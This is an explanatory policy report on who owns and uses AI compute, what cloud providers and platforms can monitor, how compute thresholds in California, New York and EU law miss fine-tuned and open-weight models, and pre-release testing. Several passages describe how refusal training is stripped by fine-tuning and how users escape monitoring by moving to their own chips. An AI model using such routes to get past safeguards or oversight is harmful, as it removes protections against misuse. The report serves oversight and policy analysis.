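# Safety oversight of AI compute outside the frontier labs

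## Who runs the world's AI chips and who can see what they do

AI compute is the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, through repeated calculation over a large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and inference is running a trained model to answer requests. All three need specialised chips, and much of the world's stock is in a small number of places. The *AI data centers* database from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Someone who wants to prevent harmful uses of AI can therefore act on physical equipment, which is rarely possible with software.

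The best-known safety rules for advanced AI come from the frontier labs, the few best-resourced developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published rules for testing its strongest models and adding safeguards as they grow more capable. It binds only the lab that wrote it, so it does not cover smaller developers, companies whose systems do not process language, or people who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually from a repository such as Hugging Face.

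Outside the frontier labs, oversight has to rely on other measures. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, can verify a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before providing service (a know-your-customer check). It can infer from outside signals whether its chips are training a model, running one or doing something else (workload classification), and its contract can prohibit certain uses (an acceptable-use policy). Platforms can moderate requests, repositories can remove models, governments can restrict exports, and suppliers further downstream can screen what people try to do with a model's output. How much these measures matter depends on how much compute lies outside those labs and who can monitor it.

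### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Google's TPUv7 is rated about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A law with a training-compute threshold applies only to runs above a set number of FLOP. US export controls use a related measure of chip power, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

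Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Neoclouds, newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips, are smaller owners. The largest, CoreWeave, owned the equivalent of around 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

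The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they depend on, while Google and Meta own enormous fleets but give their AI labs only part of them. Chips can also change users without moving or changing owners, and a list of owners would not show the change. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center near Memphis, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The deal moved about 280,000 H100e in Colossus 1 from xAI's safety rules to Anthropic's.

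### How much compute the frontier labs use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world total of AI chips delivered from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press reports on five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). By the end of 2025, deliveries came to about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Chips take time to install, and nobody publishes how long on average, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses CoreWeave's installation time of about three months as a guide. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start operating one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

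OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, or 10 to 15% of that total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. Including the labs inside Google and Meta, the five probably used less than half.

In September 2026, Epoch AI replaced these first guesses with a dataset. For each lab, Epoch AI gives every uncertain input a range, draws many random combinations, and reports the median with an interval that holds 90% of the draws. The results below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), except for the last column, which comes from the accompanying documentation.

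| Lab | Median use, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own disclosure of its data center power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and a partly guessed split |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and a largely guessed split |
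| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and tracking of its data centers |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported of those for labs that rent compute. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling, which gives roughly 945 H100e per megawatt, or about 1.8 million in total. Allowing for rounding, installation lag and uncertainty about what OpenAI meant by "capacity" lowers the median estimate slightly. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

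The Anthropic figure is less reliable. It rests mainly on a competitor's memo to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year, cheaper chips or an accounting difference might explain the gap.

To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts from about 3.4 million H100e in operation at Google. Google has said that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which gives 46% of the total, or 1.58 million H100e. Epoch AI says both percentages involve "significant guesswork". The share of Meta's compute that goes to its AI lab could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

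The claim of "under half" is probably right, though only narrowly if the lag is long. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is somewhat too high, because a two-quarter lag would also reduce the number of chips working at Google and Meta. Scaling their entries down accordingly brings the sum to roughly 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. The share would be higher if the count included the compute that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which may have been as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet.

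The intervals do not capture every weakness in the data. The dataset covers only US developers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) attributes largely to the current stage of its research. "Use" means having chips available, so an idle chip counts the same as a busy one. H100e measures rated performance, but chips with the same rating differ in memory, bandwidth and software, as Epoch AI notes, and these differences matter more for inference than for training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A share of H100e is therefore only a rough guide to a share of actual AI activity.

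### What fills the remainder

With 16 million H100e in operation, the five medians leave nearly 10 million for everyone else. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown. Its likely candidates are second- and third-tier developers of language models, inference of open-weight models, and systems outside language altogether: image, audio and video generation, robotics, biology and recommender systems. (The biological systems include biological design models, which people train on DNA, protein or similar data to predict or design biological sequences or structures.)

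Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, use a great deal of AI compute and are easy to overlook. Under Epoch AI's median assumptions, Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running at the end of 2025. About 0.8 million of these served recommendation and the rest of its core business, more than xAI had in total. The same calculation for Google gives about 0.7 million H100e for search, advertising and other internal products that do not depend on DeepMind.

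Owners outside the giants also vary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of neoclouds; firms that buy chips for control or data privacy; scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories; and "sovereign AI" projects, which non-US governments promote and private companies mostly own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds Tesla, which reports having 120,000 H100e for training. It also includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025.

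The estimates show that a rule written for five labs does not cover a large amount of computing, used by many kinds of users with little in common. The size of this remainder does not measure danger. Much of it is used to rank advertisements, and a person with harmful intentions may need very little compute, especially for inference, and would not show up in any of these totals.

### Whether the remainder will shrink

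The labs have been growing faster than the industry, so one might expect the problem to solve itself. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naïve illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Each year their share then grows by a factor of 4/3, and after *t* years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

This gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The formula passes 100% in the sixth year, so the assumptions must fail by then.

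Figures from late 2026 fit the early part of the curve fairly well. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while world capacity grew 2.6-fold. If compute grew in step with spending, the two labs' combined fleet would multiply by about 3.4 in a year and their share of world capacity by about 1.3, close to the 4/3 in the illustration. The true figures may be higher, because chips get cheaper for a given speed. Demand growth is consistent with the same trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the word fragments that language models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold.

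Still, there are good reasons to expect less than 80%. Other customers hold much of the existing compute under long contracts. A lab that wants it must buy them out, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in 2026. Meta and Google also have lucrative uses for their own chips. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027 would mean slower growth. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, after previously tripling each year.

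Money is the harder limit. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product, and already takes most of the operating profits of the companies that build the data centers. The labs can grow faster than the industry as long as they can take over compute from others. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer do this, fourfold growth would require total capital spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

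Even if the illustration came true, compute outside the two labs would shrink only as a share of the world total. A total that triples every year for five years ends up 243 times as large. The two labs' competitors and all other users would see their share fall from 80% to about 16%, but they would still have about 48 times as much compute as they do now. Oversight depends on the absolute amount, because the compute needed to fine-tune or run a given model does not rise when OpenAI builds more data centers. Consolidation would help only by limiting the number of companies able to train a frontier model.

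### Four ways of running a model

What an overseer can learn depends more on how a model reaches its user than on who owns the chips. There are four common arrangements. The developer may run the model itself and offer it through its own app or programming interface. An inference platform, which hosts models (often open-weight ones) and sells access by the request, may run it instead. A customer may install the model on chips rented from a cloud provider. Or the user may run it on their own machine.

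| Who runs the model | Who can see the customer's identity | Who can see the amount of compute | Who can see the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer | The developer | The developer; its cloud provider sees only the total | The developer |
| An inference platform | The platform, or a reseller in front of it | The platform | The platform while it answers, and later if it keeps records |
| A customer on rented chips | The cloud provider, or a reseller | The cloud provider | Normally the customer alone |
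| A user on his or her own machine | No outsider, though a seller may know who bought the chips | No outsider | No outsider |

The table is a simplification, especially for the platforms. Amazon Bedrock, the inference platform of Amazon's cloud business AWS, offers both closed and open-weight models, so a request to a frontier lab's model may never pass through the lab's own systems. According to AWS's *Data retention*, part of the Bedrock documentation, customers choose whether the platform keeps their prompts and the model's answers. Under the strictest setting, AWS does not write this data to persistent storage or share it with the model's developer. Another setting lets AWS retain the data and share it with developers according to their requirements, and customers must accept this setting to use certain models. The developer of a closed model can therefore regain some visibility into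 its use by making data sharing a condition of access. Nobody has the same leverage over an open-weight model, because the customer can run it elsewhere.

According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also use automated systems to search for violations of its own terms or the developer's, and may store or review content in limited circumstances. Software may therefore check a prompt without a person reading it and without leaving a record for later investigators.

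Some services sit between the customer and the platform that runs the model. OpenRouter, for example, forwards each request to the model the customer selects, and offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z analysed metadata (information about requests, not their text) for more than 100 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report*. Such an intermediary can see who uses which models, and how much, across many providers, while the platform may know only the intermediary.

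A cloud provider that rents out chips does not see the content of its customers' work, but it knows from billing how many chips each customer had and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the computation. A thousand H100s running for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10^24 operations at their 8-bit rating, and real work always achieves less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud providers as intermediaries for AI regulation, argues that providers can also use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to determine how much compute a customer uses and whether the work is large-scale training or inference. Rented compute can also pass through several companies. Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, and the company that owns the building may then have no idea who the final customer is.

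When people or organizations run a model on their own machines, no outsider observes what they do with it. This applies to Meta's recommender systems and the national laboratories as well as to hobbyists with desktop computers. A regulator can at least write to a large company and demand records, but it usually has no one to contact about a hobbyist's use. The last parties with any influence over that use were the developer who released the model and the repository that distributed it.

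### Four questions for judging a measure

These differences suggest four questions to put to any proposed measure:

1. Can the party responsible for the measure see the use in question?
2. Can that party stop it?
3. How easily can the user move elsewhere?
4. What lawful use or privacy does the measure sacrifice?

Different uses of AI chips are detectable from different kinds of information. A cloud provider can notice a very large training run from the amount of compute it uses, without reading any content. A request for help with a weapon may take a few seconds on one chip, and only its content distinguishes it from a student's homework. Detecting a sanctioned company requires knowing who is behind the account. A measure that relies on the wrong kind of information will fail even if people carry it out diligently.

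An organization that can see how AI is being used may not be able to stop that use. *Governing Through the Cloud* assigns cloud providers four roles: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against those who break them. A provider can stop a customer's work on its chips by closing the account. A repository can delete a model's files, but the copies people have already downloaded will still work.

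The third question, how easily a customer can switch providers, is where measures that look strong tend to weaken. When one service offers a choice of more than 60 providers, a refusal by any one of them delays the customer by only a few minutes. Someone who needs a hundred thousand chips in one place has far fewer options, because five companies own most of the world's supply. The same customer check may therefore work well against a huge training run but hardly at all against a small fine-tuning job. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats international coordination as key for providers' obligations, and ease of switching is a strong reason for it, because a rule in one country does little if customers can rent equivalent chips in another.

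Nearly everyone affected by an oversight measure will be using compute lawfully. Hospitals, law firms and competitors of the cloud provider all have reasons to keep their data private, and some firms already buy their own chips to do so. Closer inspection of rented compute will lead more of them to buy chips, and users with something to hide have an even stronger motive. A measure can therefore reduce what outsiders can see, by driving users from the cloud, where the provider at least knew their names and bills, to their own chips, where no outsider knows either.

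## Checking whether frontier safety rules reach a model

Before adding a new measure, an overseer should find out whether an existing rule already applies. It could be a lab's frontier safety framework or one of the laws on advanced AI models in California, New York and the European Union. Nearly all of these rules place duties on a model's developer. Whether they apply therefore depends mostly on who trained the model, who has changed it and who runs it, and much less on what the user does with it. The following steps settle most cases:

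1. Identify the exact version of the model, who trained it, who has modified it since, and who runs it for the user in question.
2. Check whether the original developer still controls access. If so, read its framework. If not, most of the framework no longer applies to this use.
3. Find or estimate the training compute, and compare it with 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.
4. Compare the developer's annual revenue with $500 million, and find out whether the model is available in the EU or New York.
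5. If the weights are open, read the licence for restrictions and fees.
6. If someone other than the developer has modified the model, compare the compute used for the modification with the original training compute.
7. Write down who has a duty that covers this use, and whether that party can still act on it. Often nobody does.

Many developers do not publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it. One way is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually achieve. The other way starts from the model's size and data:

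training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter during training takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. Epoch AI lists one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models as having 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, so counting them all would overstate its compute about tenfold.

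### What is left of a framework when the lab does not run the model

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, specifies what a large developer's framework must describe. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, includes tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards that depend on the results, the use of outside assessors, security of model weights and the response to incidents. The safeguards can include monitoring users, banning accounts and withdrawing a model. What becomes of each part depends on who runs the model:

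| Part of the framework | Another company hosts a closed model for the lab | Another company hosts open weights | The user runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The lab can repeat them | Results hold for the original version | Results hold for the original version |
| Security of weights | The host must protect them too | Ends at release | Ends at release |
| Monitoring of users | Depends on the terms between lab and host | The host decides | Ends |
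| Account bans | The host, or the lab through the host | The host only | Ends |
| Withdrawal | The lab can end the arrangement | One host can stop; others need not | Ends |

Capability test results stay useful the longest after a model's weights are released, but they describe the model on the day of release, not a version that someone has since fine-tuned. This increases the importance of pre-release testing and data filtering, which the next section covers. The requirement to secure weights ends at release, because SB 53 requires a framework to cover only "unreleased model weights".

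Monitoring, automated filters and bans all require control over access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats these options as permanently lost once a model's weights are published. Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds a safeguard into the weights, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests.

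Frontier safety rules may not reach a model even if a frontier lab made it. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so it cannot ban anyone from using a downloaded copy. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of California's threshold, so the framework that the state requires would not cover it either.

### California and New York

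SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and has many possible uses. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

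Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller company above the 10^26 threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Releasing weights counts as deployment, so an open-weight developer above the threshold has the same duties as a closed one.

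The law doesn't cover developers whose models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable those models are. It also doesn't cover makers of narrow systems, cloud providers, inference platforms or users. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions.

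It is less clear whether someone who fine-tunes another developer's model counts as a frontier developer. The definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" 10^26 operations of computing power. The more natural reading is that the person must have used that much themselves, or plan to, and almost nobody who fine-tunes a model uses anywhere near that much. The doubt arises because the compute count includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. Read alone, that clause might make a frontier developer of anyone who does even an hour's fine-tuning on a model trained with 10^26 operations.

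New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and signed amendments in March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* gives the compute threshold as 10^26 FLOP. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that a revenue test now determines who is a large frontier developer. The Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A model on a laptop in Brooklyn may meet that condition, but the Act does not apply if the model's developer used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department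 of Financial Services will administer the Act and share enforcement with the attorney general.

Congress may override both laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It is worth checking whether either draft has advanced when using the procedure above. The White House also has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The scheme does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

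### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers models trained with much less compute. Its basic duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the compute threshold can be. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

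A provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

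The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. None of the other compute tests described here allows this, and it is the most direct legal way to apply the rules to a capable open-weight model trained with relatively little compute.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models only from documenting the model and, if they are based outside Europe, from appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a data summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. To qualify, the model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it without payment. A licence that bans commercial use or requires large companies to obtain a separate licence does not qualify. Many models described as "open" may therefore have open weights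 but not count as open-source under the Act.

The provider is normally whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. If a developer uploads a model to a repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this test.

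Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, that would stop only the provider's own distribution.

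### A worked example

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of its own:

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is roughly one 24,000th of 10^25. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, half its 8-bit rating. Eight of them at 40% utilisation deliver about 3.2 × 10^15 a second and finish in about 37 hours, or 295 chip-hours. (Memory limits may force the company to use more chips for less time, which changes the bill little.)

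Anthropic's rent for xAI's Colossus chips works out at no more than about $6 per H100e-hour, and at that rate the job would cost about $1,800. A small customer would have a different contract and pay a different price, but even at $10 an hour the job would cost only about $3,000.

The table shows how much data the company would need to reach each legal threshold by fine-tuning alone.

| Threshold | FLOP | Tokens needed with this model |
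|---|---|---|
| EU, modifier of an ordinary model, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| EU, one third of this model's training compute | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| EU, modifier of a systemic-risk model, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 24 trillion |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 240 trillion |

If the whole model is fine-tuned, the number of parameters cancels out of the one-third test, and the threshold is a third of the tokens the original developer used. A modifier who used one billion tokens on a model trained on 15 trillion is far below that threshold.

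The original developer's training compute is below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds. If it offers the model in the EU under an open-source licence, it needs a copyright policy and a data summary. Neither the company that fine-tuned the model nor the cloud provider that rented out the chips has any duty under the three laws. Nobody has to test whether the fine-tuned version will help with something the original refused.

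Lowering the compute thresholds would not solve this. A threshold low enough to cover a 37-hour job on eight chips would also cover a hospital adapting a model to its own records, and the two cannot be told apart by how much compute they use.

### Capable models below the thresholds

The thresholds also miss whole models close to the frontier. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

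| Model | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

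Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 6 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with less than a fifth of the compute. It scored about the same as Grok 4, which used an estimated 86 times as much compute. All three open-weight models fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, was also below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, if the compute estimate is right. These models are at least ten months old, and later open-weight models may well have crossed 10^25, but training compute is a poor guide to capability when models differ so much in training efficiency and release date.

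### How far open-weight models trail

People usually defend rules centred on the labs by arguing that new dangerous abilities appear at the frontier first. California's legislature took this view when it chose to track the most advanced systems without burdening the smaller companies behind them. The argument is weaker the sooner others catch up.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gap had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The same gap in points can correspond to different lags in months, depending on how fast closed models are improving at the time. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

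Newer figures show longer gaps and cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Government testers found a similar range. In July 2026 AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It got as far as a model almost seven months older on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to bring out their best performance. CAISI,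 the US government's counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide. Four months is therefore near the short end of a plausible range that runs to about ten.

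### What the gap means for rules centred on the labs

On every one of these measures closed models are still ahead, so the first part of the defence holds for general abilities. Testing a handful of labs does give the earliest warning of what many other people will soon be able to do. (It holds less well for specialised systems such as biological design models, which can be hazardous at a small fraction of the compute.)

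The warning is short, though, compared with the time governments take to act. New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. By every estimate above, open-weight models take less time than that to match the best closed models available on the day of the vote. Software can be fixed faster, so a few months' notice can be very useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards.

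Once open-weight models gain an ability, it may also be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, shows how few checks a model with dangerous abilities may face before release. In August 2026, Z.ai judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

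More dangerous open-weight models may follow soon. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. A lag of four to ten months would bring open-weight equivalents between August 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3, released in August, apparently did not reach that level, because its lag of six to seven months puts it level with closed models from before either of the two was out. Defenders who are counting on the lag may have only until early 2027.

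## What a developer can do before releasing weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so its last chance to influence every copy is before release. It can test what a determined misuser could modify the model to do, keep dangerous material out of the training data, release the model in stages or not at all, and attach licence terms. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is weaker, because people who have the weights can undo it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or motive to do so, and the concern is the few who are highly motivated.

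### Testing what a misuser could make of the model

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently the released version refuses unsafe requests, but that rate means little once someone has changed the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers came closer to measuring the real risk by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then testing the result (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

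OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions behind the release decision. One was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss cut refusals to almost zero while general ability held up. Its biology scores then rose substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and had become better at searching the web. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that it had rated below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528,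 an open-weight model, with web access. The extra training made almost no difference in hacking. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints, and most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools rather than a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they probably overstated its lead over rival open models. This makes their finding of a small advance more convincing. Their finding that an attacker could not reach High is less certain, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

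Comparing a new model with existing open models also has a flaw that better testing would not fix. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the worst one already available, small increases can add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

The hacking result now looks outdated. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every gain came from later training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai is an established lab and no doubt better equipped than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Still, further training can evidently add a great deal of hacking ability once the base model is good enough.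 A worst-case test covers only the training methods available when it is run, and released weights stay in circulation for years.

Developers still have reason to test worst-case fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats it as a necessary step before an open release, and calls for auditors to have full access to the weights. At present a developer can often decline, because models such as gpt-oss-120b fall below the legal compute thresholds.

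### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can test a model to help decide whether to release it. The developer can also filter the training data, which changes the model that people receive. The rationale is that if a model never learned a subject, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover and must teach the model that subject.

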